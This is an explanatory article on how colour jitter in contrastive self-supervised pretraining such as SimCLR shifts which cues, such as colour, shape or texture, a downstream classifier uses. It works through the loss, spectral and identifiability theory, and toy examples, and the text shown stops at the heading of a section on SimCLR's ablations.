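# How colour jitter in contrastive pretraining changes which image features a classifier uses

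## Contrastive pretraining, colour jitter and what it means to prefer a feature

Contrastive pretraining trains an image network without labels. The network receives two randomly altered copies of each picture and learns to give them similar internal descriptions, while giving different pictures different ones. The alterations usually include cropping and random changes of colour, called colour jitter. Engineers then train a classifier on the network's output, using labelled images, for a task such as telling bird species apart. If the network has learned to describe a red and a magenta copy of one picture in much the same way, its output contains little information about colour, so the classifier tends to rely on other properties of the image.

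Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs in which every fire engine is red and every car is blue, and then shows it a blue fire engine. If it answers "car", it has followed colour. If it answers "fire engine", it has followed shape, or perhaps something else that goes with fire engines, such as the ladder. Properties that predict a label are called cues, or features. Colour and shape each predicted every label in training, so you cannot tell from the training images which cue the classifier relies on. A classifier's feature preference is the cue it follows when cues that were all predictive in training disagree at test time. Measuring it requires red cars as well as blue fire engines, so that errors from a classifier that answers "fire engine" to everything cancel out, since it would seem to follow shape on the blue fire engines and colour on the red cars.

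*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) traces such preferences to two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. On artificial datasets, nonlinear networks preferred the more available of two equally predictive cues. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available cue even if it was less predictive. Colour jitter during pretraining reduces the availability of colour. Colour still predicts "fire engine" as well as it did before, but it is harder to extract from the pretrained network's features.

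### Present, decodable and used

Three claims about a cue are easy to confuse. A cue is present in an image if the pixels contain it, as they contain both the blue paint and the outline of the fire engine. It is decodable from a network's representation (the list of numbers the network computes from the image) if a simple classifier can predict it from those numbers. A classifier uses the cue if its answer depends on it. If it uses colour, for example, repainting the fire engine and changing nothing else would change the answer.

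Decodability is the easiest to measure. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze a network and trained a linear layer to identify the colour, shape or texture of each image from the activations at a given layer. They found colour perfectly decodable from upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. An untrained network does not use colour for anything, so a high decoding score does not show that a network uses a feature.

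Trained networks show the same gap. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A linear classifier using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Yet when AlexNet's own classification matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape in only 37.5 per cent of cases.

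The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. They copied the activations of single patches from one image's run into another's and checked whether the model's count changed. In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the count from the object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying their activations did not change the model's count. Copying activations from patches in the middle layers did change it, although the count was only weakly decodable there.

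Another weakness of decoding tests is that the decoder may pick up something correlated with the property in question, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes in a review of interpretability methods. A colour decoder trained on the fire engines and cars above could get perfect scores from a representation that contained only shape. The images have to vary colour and shape independently for the score to show whether the representation contains colour.

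### SimCLR step by step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method with few parts. Each training step takes a batch of *N* unlabelled images and applies two random augmentations (alterations) to each image, producing two views of it. The default augmentation crops the image at random to between 8 and 100 per cent of its area, resizes the crop, flips it half the time, distorts its colours and blurs it half the time. The batch then holds 2*N* views, and the two views of each image form a positive pair.

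Each view passes through an encoder *f*, usually a ResNet-50, which outputs a representation *h* of 2,048 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer, the projection head *g*, then maps *h* to a shorter vector *z*, by default of 128 numbers. The training loss applies to *z*. For a positive pair of views *i* and *j* it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

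Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive constant, and a small τ magnifies differences in similarity. 𝟙 equals 1 when *k* differs from *i* and 0 otherwise, which excludes comparing a view with itself. We can read the fraction as the probability of picking view *i*'s partner from all the other views in the batch. Chen and colleagues average the loss over every positive pair in both orders, and call this loss NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross entropy.

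The wrong partners are called negatives. SimCLR uses the other 2(*N* − 1) views already in the batch, so a batch of 8,192 images provides 16,382 negatives. One of these may show another fire engine. Because the loss does not take categories into account, it pushes two fire engines apart just as it would a fire engine and a car.

A batch of two images is enough to see the arithmetic. Take one red fire engine and one blue car, with cropping as the only augmentation, and suppose that the head's output records nothing except colour, (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue. Set τ to 0.5. Each view then has similarity 1 with its partner and 0 with the two negatives, so that

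$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0} + e^{0}} = -\log \frac{7.39}{9.39} \approx 0.24$$

All four terms are equal, so the loss for the batch is also 0.24. If the network gave every view the same output, the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10. Colour alone therefore provides most of the possible reduction in loss, even if the network does not detect the ladder on one of the vehicles.

After pretraining, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier did more than 10 percentage points better on the encoder's output, *h*, than on the head's output, *z*. An output is invariant to a change in the input if it hardly changes in response. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the head produces much of the invariance that training rewards, which lets *h* keep information that *z* loses. To check, they trained small networks to identify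 from *h* or *z* which augmentation had been applied to an image. When rotation was among the augmentations, the networks identified the rotation 67.6 per cent of the time from *h* and 25.6 per cent from *z*, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

The result for colour is less clear-cut. Whether a view was in colour or greyscale could be predicted with 99.3 per cent accuracy from *h* and 97.4 per cent from *z*, compared with 80 per cent by guessing. So *z*, the vector to which the loss applies, retains considerable information about colour distortion. But these figures only measure whether a picture can be identified as grey, which is much cruder information than the colour of a car in it.

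### What colour jitter does to an image

SimCLR's colour distortion consists of colour jitter followed by random conversion to greyscale. A single strength parameter *s* (default 1) sets the ranges of the jitter. The program draws each change at random from its range, separately for each view, and applies it to pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Property | Operation | Range at strength *s* | Range at *s* = 1 |
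|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | add a constant | −0.8*s* to 0.8*s* | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| Contrast | multiply by a factor | 1 − 0.8*s* to 1 + 0.8*s* | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Saturation | multiply by a factor | 1 − 0.8*s* to 1 + 0.8*s* | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Hue | shift around the colour circle | −0.2*s* to 0.2*s* of a full turn | −72° to 72° |

Each view receives colour jitter with probability 0.8 and greyscale conversion with probability 0.2. A view therefore receives neither with probability 0.16, and both views of an image receive neither in only about one pair in forty.

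Other software uses the same name for somewhat different operations. PyTorch's *ColorJitter* function multiplies brightness by a random factor, whereas SimCLR's published TensorFlow code adds a constant, which can turn a black pixel grey. PyTorch's hue setting goes up to 0.5 in either direction, which covers the whole colour circle. Two experiments that both report "colour jitter" may therefore have changed the colours in quite different ways.

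At SimCLR's default strength, a hue shift can turn a red fire engine or a blue car magenta, which is 60° from both hues, but it can't turn red into blue, which is 120° away. Suppose that in the toy batch one view of the fire engine and one view of the car become magenta, and that the colour-only network outputs (0.71, 0.71) for magenta. The loss rises from 0.24 to 1.07, only slightly below the 1.10 of a network that gives the same output for every image. If the output instead encoded the vehicle's outline, with (1, 0) for the engine and (0, 1) for the car, the loss would stay at 0.24.

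### Linear probe and fine-tuning

There are two common ways of putting a pretrained encoder to work. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the final predictor as

$$f_{v,B}(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$$

where *g* with parameters *B* is now the encoder (not the projection head of SimCLR) and *v* is a vector of weights for a linear classifier on top. A linear probe keeps *B* frozen at its pretrained value and learns only *v*. Fine-tuning starts from the same *B* and updates both.

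A linear probe cannot recover information that the encoder discards. If the encoder gives a red and a blue fire engine identical representations, every choice of *v* gives them identical scores, however many labelled images are available. Real encoders rarely go that far and are more likely to leave a small difference between the two, which a probe can use only by putting large weights on it. Chen and colleagues penalise large weights when they fit their transfer probes, which favours the cues that the encoder represents strongly.

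Fine-tuning can rebuild the colour features that pretraining removed, because the colour is still in the pixels. Chen and colleagues also drop colour distortion at this stage and keep only crops and flips, so the network is no longer trained to ignore colour. In their results on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species, a linear probe on a SimCLR-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 37.4 per cent accuracy, against 53.7 for a network pretrained with labels. After fine-tuning, the two networks reached 75.9 and 75.8. Both had been pretrained with the same strong colour augmentation, so colour jitter alone cannot explain the gap before fine-tuning. A network trained on Birdsnap from scratch reached 76.1, which suggests that on this dataset fine-tuning had overwritten most of what pretraining contributed, good or bad.

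The effect of fine-tuning depends on the training images. Kumar and colleagues show that each update to a linear encoder *B* is built from the training inputs, so fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged in directions those inputs do not span. By that reasoning, a network fine-tuned on greyscale scans would treat colour roughly as it did after pretraining.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a cue to test whether biases survive transfer. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on the result, and adapted it to new datasets without the squares. Adding the square to a test image then caused misclassifications, more of them with a frozen encoder than after full fine-tuning. When the researchers scattered the square evenly over all classes of the new training set, so that it did not predict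 the class, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. Similarly, the abstract of Wang and Russakovsky's *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models can inherit bias but that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data correct it. Salman and colleagues studied excess sensitivity to a cue, whereas colour jitter produces a lack of sensitivity, so their experiment supports the point about colour only by analogy.

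Fine-tuning is not always the better choice when cues conflict. Across ten datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning averaged 59 per cent accuracy and linear probing 66 per cent on test images that differed from the training images. On images like those in training, fine-tuning was ahead, 85 per cent to 83. The blue fire engine differs from the training images, and fine-tuning on red engines and blue cars could well make the encoder respond to paint colour again.

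### Less colour is not the same as more semantic

Writers on contrastive learning often call its representations semantic. A semantic feature is one tied to what the image depicts, such as the category of the object. Shape, texture and colour are visual properties, and any of them may or may not be semantic. For example, a zebra's stripes are texture and help greatly in identifying the animal, while the outline of a sleeping cat may be of little help. Shape means the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Texture is a looser term, which Hermann and colleagues use in their study of texture bias to cover natural surfaces such as dog fur, small units that repeat across space, and surface noise. Colour means the hue, saturation and brightness of the surfaces.

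Whether colour counts as semantic depends on the labels. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) argue that ignoring surface colour helps a model recognise cars and chairs, which come in any colour, but harms its recognition of birds and food, where colour helps distinguish the classes.

Fine distinctions seem to be hard for contrastive encoders more generally. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) pretrained SimCLR on a million images from each of several datasets and fitted linear probes. On ImageNet the probe reached 64.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.1 per cent for a network trained with labels from the start. On iNat21, which has 10,000 species of plants and animals, the figures were 49.3 and 79.1 per cent. Cole and colleagues suspect that the contrastive loss favours coarse features. They did not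 isolate the effect of colour, so the result is evidence about how well "semantic" describes SimCLR, but not about colour jitter itself.

Removing one cue also does not determine which cue replaces it. A greyscale photograph keeps its textures and background, and either can predict a label. The vehicle classifier might switch from relying on paint colour to relying on the road surface behind the fire station, which does not define a fire engine any better than red does.

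## Theory: how colour jitter changes the features a classifier uses

Theories of contrastive learning predict that the cue that the augmentations change least will replace colour, because a cue helps to lower the training loss only if it stays the same in both views of an image. On the vehicle photographs, colour jitter would then lead the network to rely on the ladder or the road surface, whichever the crops disturb less. But many cues may survive the usual augmentations about equally well, in which case the network's architecture and the training procedure also matter.

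An invented example with two cues makes much of this calculable. Each image has a shape, fire engine or car, and a colour, red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common in the unlabelled pretraining images. Write each cue as a bit that is +1 (fire engine, red) or −1 (car, blue). The augmentations flip the bits at random, separately in each view. Cropping flips the shape bit with probability *q*, since a tight crop of a fire engine can pass for a car, and colour jitter flips the colour bit with probability *p*. A flip probability of *p* shrinks the average value of a bit by a factor of 1 − 2*p* in each view, so the correlations between two views of the same image are

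$$L_s = (1-2q)^2, \qquad L_c = (1-2p)^2$$

for shape and colour. Let *q* be 0.1, which makes $L_s$ equal to 0.64. Without colour jitter *p* is 0 and $L_c$ is 1. With *p* = 0.25, $L_c$ falls to 0.25. These probabilities are only an illustration, since actual jitter shifts hues gradually and does not swap red for blue.

### Alignment and spread

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, multiply NT-Xent, SimCLR's loss, by its temperature τ and rewrite it as a sum of two terms:

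$$\tau\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)}\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}_{\text{alignment}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tau\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}_{\text{spread}}$$

The alignment term averages over positive pairs and is lowest when both views of each image get the same output. The spread term averages over all views and is lower when their outputs point in different directions. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call the spread uniformity. They prove that as the number of negatives *M* grows, the loss minus log *M* approaches

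$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where *f* gives each view an output of length 1, (*x*, *y*) is a positive pair and *x*⁻ is an unrelated view. Identical outputs for both views minimise the alignment part. Outputs that cover the sphere evenly minimise the spread part, provided some encoder can produce them.

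In the two-bit example, suppose that the output is a single number equal to one of the bits. Either bit is +1 for half of the views and −1 for the other half, so the spread part is the same for shape and colour, with or without jitter. The alignment part differs because the average similarity of a positive pair is the correlation of that bit between the two views. With τ = 1, the limit is 0.43 minus this correlation, which gives −0.57 for colour without jitter and −0.21 for shape. Jitter with *p* = 0.25 raises the value for colour to 0.18, because the two views of one image often get different colour bits. A constant output gives 0, so the network would do better to ignore the image than to output its jittered colour.

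Good alignment and uniformity scores do not guarantee a useful representation. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) constructs positive pairs for which an encoder achieves perfect alignment and perfect uniformity while downstream accuracy is no better than guessing. In a similar case, an encoder could space many photographs evenly around a circle, alternating fire engines with cars, and map both views of each photograph to the same point. The points would be aligned and well spread, but any straight line would leave about as many cars as fire engines on each side.

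On their account, overlap usually prevents this, because different images of the same class can produce nearly the same view. In their example, close crops of two cars' tyres look much alike, so aligning each car with its own tyre also brings the two cars' representations closer together. Colour jitter should add to this overlap, since a greyscale copy of a red fire engine can closely resemble a greyscale copy of a blue one. If augmentations are too strong, views of different classes also start to overlap and the classes merge.

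### The spectral account

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe this overlap as a graph. Every possible view is a node, and the weight of the link between two nodes is the probability of drawing them together as a positive pair. The two-bit example has four nodes. If one view shows a red fire engine, its partner shows the following, with *q* = 0.1:

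| Partner view | No jitter (*p* = 0) | Jitter (*p* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Red fire engine | 82% | 51% |
| Blue fire engine | 0% | 31% |
| Red car | 18% | 11% |
| Blue car | 0% | 7% |

Without jitter, the graph splits into a red half and a blue half with no links between them. With jitter, a red fire engine is linked more strongly to blue fire engines than to red cars, and the easiest way to cut the graph in two is to separate fire engines from cars.

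Spectral clustering is a classical method for finding such cuts from the eigenvectors of a matrix of link weights. HaoChen and colleagues designed a contrastive loss that carries it out with a neural network:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x^+}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,x^-}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Like NT-Xent, the spectral contrastive loss combines an alignment term for positive pairs with a penalty on similarity between unrelated views. If the encoder has *k* outputs and can represent any function, the loss is minimised when those outputs are the *k* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. This solution is unique only up to a rotation of the outputs. The eigenvectors also need rescaling for how common each view is, unless all views are equally common.

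Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, extend the result to other contrastive losses and put it in terms of correlation. Start from a view *a*, draw a partner *a′* as in a positive pair, and look for functions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f(a')\mid a] = \lambda f(a)$$

These are the eigenfunctions. For any eigenfunction that is not constant, λ is the correlation between its values in the two views. If it is scaled to unit size, its average squared change between views is 2 − 2λ. The shape bit and the colour bit are eigenfunctions with λ = $L_s$ and λ = $L_c$ respectively. The average squared change is therefore 0.72 for shape, and for colour it is 0 without jitter and 1.5 with it.

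Johnson and colleagues show that NT-Xent, a logistic variant of it and the spectral loss all train a network to approximate the same quantity, which they call the positive-pair kernel (NT-Xent determines it only up to a factor). It is the ratio of how often two views occur as a positive pair to how often they would occur together by chance. For views with bits (*s*, *c*) and (*s′*, *c′*) it equals

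$$K_+ = (1 + L_s ss')(1 + L_c cc') = 1 + L_s\,ss' + L_c\,cc' + L_sL_c\,(sc)(s'c')$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of two vectors, one for each view, with the components

$$\big(1,\ \sqrt{L_s}\,s,\ \sqrt{L_c}\,c,\ \sqrt{L_sL_c}\,sc\big)$$

The square roots appear because each view has its own copy of the cue, and the product of the two copies must equal the correlation. Jitter at *p* = 0.25 halves the colour component, from ±1 to ±0.5, and leaves the shape component at ±0.8.

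Keeping the most correlated functions is also a good strategy when the later task is unknown. Johnson and colleagues prove this assuming only that the function to be predicted changes little between views. The *d* eigenfunctions with the largest λ then give a linear predictor the smallest worst-case squared error of any representation with *d* features.

HaoChen and colleagues show that the error of a linear probe is at most α/ρ², up to constants and logarithmic factors. α is the error of a classifier that has to name the class from a single view, and ρ measures how hard it is to cut the graph of augmented views into *k*/2 pieces. On vehicles, jitter can link red and blue fire engines, which raises ρ while barely raising α. If two bird species differ mainly in colour, jitter makes them harder to tell apart from one view, which raises α and weakens the guarantee.

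The spectral account describes an ideal optimum, and a working encoder is several steps removed from it. In SimCLR the kernel is the exponential of the similarity divided by τ, so the square-root scaling applies to features extracted from that kernel by kernel principal component analysis, not directly to *z*. Engineers then discard *z* and use *h*. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on two artificial tasks for which they could calculate the true eigenfunctions, and with enough tuning the networks recovered them well. Constraints on the output, including some that SimCLR imposes, made the recovery worse, as did weak augmentation. Their optimality result also assumes that pretraining and the downstream task have the same distribution of views, which is false when engineers drop colour jitter for fine-tuning.

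### From correlation to preference

Now train a linear classifier on the two-bit features, using only red fire engines (label +1) and blue cars (label −1). Both bits equal the label, so infinitely many weightings fit the training images perfectly. Take the one with the smallest weights, the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent on the squared error also reaches if it starts from zero. The constant and the product *sc* have the same values on every training image and get zero weight. The other weights are

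$$v_s = \frac{\sqrt{L_s}}{L_s+L_c}, \qquad v_c = \frac{\sqrt{L_c}}{L_s+L_c}$$

A blue fire engine has *s* = +1 and *c* = −1, so the classifier's output for it is

$$v_s\sqrt{L_s} - v_c\sqrt{L_c} = \frac{L_s - L_c}{L_s + L_c}$$

The classifier follows shape if the output is positive and colour if it is negative. By symmetry, a red car gives the same result in favour of shape.

| Colour flips, *p* | $L_c$ | Output in favour of shape | Cue followed |
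|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.22 | colour |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.12 | colour |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0 | neither |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.44 | shape |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 | shape |

The classifier's preference switches between colour and shape where *p* equals *q*. Colour jitter can therefore shift the preference to shape without erasing colour, as long as it makes colour less stable between views than shape is under cropping. Harsher cropping makes shape less stable and can reverse the shift. With *q* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.1, for example, the output is −0.44 and the classifier prefers colour again. An ordinary penalty on large weights shrinks the output but does not change its sign.

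Colour remains perfectly decodable at *p* = 0.25, since the feature is the colour bit times 0.5. The classifier follows shape because a feature of size 0.8 needs less weight than a feature of size 0.5 to produce the same output. If the features are first standardised, by dividing each by its standard deviation over the pretraining views, shape and colour both have size 1. The output for a blue fire engine is then 0, so the classifier no longer prefers shape. This is consistent with a lemma of HaoChen and colleagues that an invertible linear change of the features, such as rescaling them, leaves the error of the best possible linear probe unchanged. The scaling therefore affects which of several perfect solutions a training method picks, and two laboratories could report different preferences for the same encoder if only one of them standardised its features.

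Standardising no longer helps if the encoder has too few outputs. With two outputs, an encoder that minimises the spectral loss keeps the constant and the more correlated of the two bits. Without jitter that bit is colour, and a linear probe could not distinguish a red fire engine from a red car. With *p* = 0.25 the encoder keeps shape and loses colour. Jitter can therefore change which feature a classifier relies on either by shrinking the colour feature or by removing it from the representation. A linear probe can still recover the colour only in the first case.

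### When colour belongs to the content

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, treat the loss of a cue as all or nothing. They model an image as *f*(*c*, *s*), where the content *c* is the same in both views and the style *s* may change. For the version of their theorem closest to SimCLR they assume the following:

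- Content and style are continuous variables with a density that is positive almost everywhere, and *f* is smooth with a smooth inverse, so an image determines both.
- Augmentation leaves the content exactly as it was.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one.
- The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and it minimises the average squared distance between the outputs for two views, minus the entropy of the outputs.

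The entropy serves as the spread term, and with many negatives the contrastive loss approaches an objective of this kind. The theorem states that the output is an invertible function of the content alone, so the encoder keeps all of the content and none of the style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this to explain SimCLR's classification accuracy. They count object class as content because it survives both crops and colour distortion.

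Content in this sense is whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, which need not match what a label describes. A robin's red breast helps identify the bird, but if jitter changes the red, the colour counts as style under this definition, and the theorem guarantees that the encoder loses it.

The strength of the jitter makes no difference in the theorem, because even a slight change of hue satisfies the assumption about style. This is hard to reconcile with practice, where mild jitter presumably removes less colour than strong jitter, and the spectral account fits that difference better. The theorem also doesn't cover the two-bit example, because the example's variables are not continuous and, with *q* = 0.1, even shape sometimes changes between views, so nothing counts as content.

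A representation that discards a style variable can still predict it if style depends on content. If most fire engines are red, for example, a representation that records only "fire engine" will still predict red. In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in content and in style the representation could predict (R², where 1 is perfect). R² for content was at least 0.98 throughout. R² for style was 0.07 when the style variables were independent of one another and all changed between views, but 0.80 when style depended on content.

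To test common augmentations, they rendered scenes containing one of seven objects, with known positions, rotations and hues, and trained a ResNet-18 with eight outputs. Simple predictors then tried to recover each property from those outputs. A selection of the scores:

| How the views differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
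| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Hues changed in the scene itself | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

With large crops alone, the network kept the background hue perfectly and most of the object's hue, but learned little about the object's class or position. Adding colour distortion removed the background hue and raised the class score from 0.28 to 0.97, as the theory predicts. Some of the object's hue remained predictable, perhaps because the scenes tie an object's hue to its class. The results seem to give less support to the assumption that augmentation changes only style. Colour distortion alone gave a class score of 0.42, whereas changing the hues in the scene before rendering gave 1.00, so distorting the pixels of a rendered image must do more than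 change its hues.

Even where the theorem holds, it does not determine which cue a classifier will use, because it recovers the content variables only as a block, up to an invertible change. Multiplying one output by ten is such a change, and it would make a minimum-norm classifier rely heavily on whatever cue that output carries. In *Variance Fingerprints*, Smith (2026) shows how augmentations could separate the variables within the block. Each image gets its own augmentation strengths, which the learner also receives, and the variance of each content variable responds to those strengths in its own way. Under Gaussian assumptions, distinct responses identify the individual variables up to order, scale and offset. Applying this method to colour jitter with recorded strengths might give colour its own output, but a minimum-norm classifier's preference would still depend on the scale of that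 output, which the method does not fix. Smith tested the method on synthetic data and simple drawn shapes, but not on the colours of photographs.

*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to let the network keep a cue that changes between views. Zhang and colleagues argue that standard methods compare views with a similarity function too simple to describe how natural pairs, such as successive video frames, differ. Features behind the unexplained differences raise the loss, so the network may drop them. The proposed method adds a variable, inferred from both views, that describes the change between them, and a penalty that stops this variable from simply copying the second view. In the two-bit example, the variable could record whether the colour flipped. Red in one view plus "flipped" then predicts blue in the other,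 so colour again helps align the views. Zhang and colleagues also point out that brightness jitter, applied across all pixels, does not reproduce the way lighting varies across objects, so invariance to jitter need not give invariance to real changes of light.

### What the network and the optimiser add

The theories so far derive the representation from the loss and the augmentations, and mostly assume the network can compute any function. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue that the loss and augmentations alone don't determine the outcome. In their counterexample, each input has many coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. The augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1, much as jitter weakens a cue that is irrelevant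 to the label.

Such a factor never changes a sign, so every view still identifies the exact input it came from. An encoder that can compute anything could recover the input and assign it whatever output it likes, including outputs that are useless for the label. Saunshi and colleagues exhibited one such encoder and compared it with trained ones:

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
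|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed encoders have the same loss, but one gives perfect accuracy and the other does no better than chance. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the worst loss and the best accuracy, because it is too limited to learn the useless solutions. Adding only weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, raised accuracy by 15 points with almost no change in loss.

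SimCLR's saturation change resembles this augmentation. A factor between 0.2 and 1.8 makes a fire engine's red paler or stronger but does not change its hue, so a sufficiently flexible network could still read the hue from either view. Hue jitter and greyscale conversion damage this cue more. Researchers disagree about how much the views of different photographs overlap in practice. HaoChen and colleagues hold that the graph over all possible images is sparse but connected enough, while Saunshi and colleagues argue that the overlap is too small to explain the success of contrastive learning. They also prove that, without any overlap, a guarantee cannot be informative unless it takes the network into account.

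Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that with almost no overlap, many eigenvalues lie close to 1, and that trained networks in their experiments stop matching the theory in this case. The two-bit formula suggests why. With flip probabilities of 0.02 for shape and 0.01 for colour, the output for a blue fire engine is −0.02, and a small advantage that the network gives one of the cues could reverse it.

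HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, respond by including the network in the theory. They show that when a network has limited capacity, contrastive learning recovers the groupings that suit its architecture but not many others in the data. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), the contrastive loss fails to recover the geometry of the underlying variables with any amount of data unless the sampled pairs satisfy a diversity condition. When they don't, the structure of the network has to make up for it.

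The optimiser also matters, because training tends to find simple solutions first, which is called simplicity bias. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) studies the role of this bias in feature suppression, where a model fails to learn one cue because an easier one already solves the training objective.

The two-bit example can show a version of this if colour is the louder cue in the pixels. Let the input contain the shape bit at size 1 and the colour bit at size 2, and train one weight for each with the spectral loss. If $m_s$ and $m_c$ are the sizes of the two cues in the output, gradient descent with very small steps gives

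$$\frac{dm_s}{dt} = 4\,m_s\,(L_s - m_s^2), \qquad \frac{dm_c}{dt} = 16\,m_c\,(L_c - m_c^2)$$

The factor for colour is four times as large because the size of the input enters twice, once in the output and once in the gradient. Both cues converge to the values of the spectral account, $\sqrt{L_s}$ and $\sqrt{L_c}$, but at different speeds. With *p* = 0.25 and both cues starting at 0.01, colour grows faster at first despite the jitter, and at *t* = 1 a minimum-norm classifier's output for a blue fire engine is −0.79, firmly in favour of colour. By *t* = 2 colour has stopped growing, shape has overtaken it, and the output is +0.35, approaching its final value of +0.44. With the same images and jitter, a classifier would therefore follow colour if its encoder was trained briefly and shape if it was trained fully.

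## Pretraining runs with and without colour jitter

If colour jitter works by making the colours in two views of an image less similar, a network pretrained without it should learn colour at the expense of other cues. Researchers have mostly tested this by changing the augmentations, pretraining again and fitting a linear probe on ImageNet. The probe's accuracy is only indirect evidence of which cues it uses, because classifiers that use different cues can be equally accurate.

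### The colour-histogram shortcut

A colour histogram counts how many pixels have each colour or intensity and ignores where they are. Two crops of a fire engine photograph usually have similar histograms, since both contain a lot of red paint and some grey road. Chen and colleagues plotted the pixel intensities of several crops from two photographs and found that the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart. They conjecture that a network trained with cropping alone uses these histograms to match crops. Colour distortion makes the histograms less similar because it changes the colours of each crop separately.

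A rough count of information suggests that the network could match two views of an image by their colour histograms alone. Most of the SimCLR ablations use batches of 4,096 images, so the network has to pick a view's partner from 8,191 candidates, which takes about 13 bits. A histogram can easily hold that much information without encoding object parts such as ladders or wheels.

*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) describes similar problems in two earlier methods. Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained networks to predict the relative position of image patches and found that the networks relied on chromatic aberration, the faint colour fringes that a lens produces. Bojanowski and Joulin found that their network emphasised colour, so they replaced the colour input with the output of a Sobel filter, which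 keeps mainly edges. Colour jitter is less drastic because it leaves colour in the input but makes it unreliable.

Chen and colleagues used histograms to show that their crop-only networks could match views by colour. They did not test directly whether the networks did so, and the evidence that they did comes from what happens when the augmentations change.

### SimCLR's ablations

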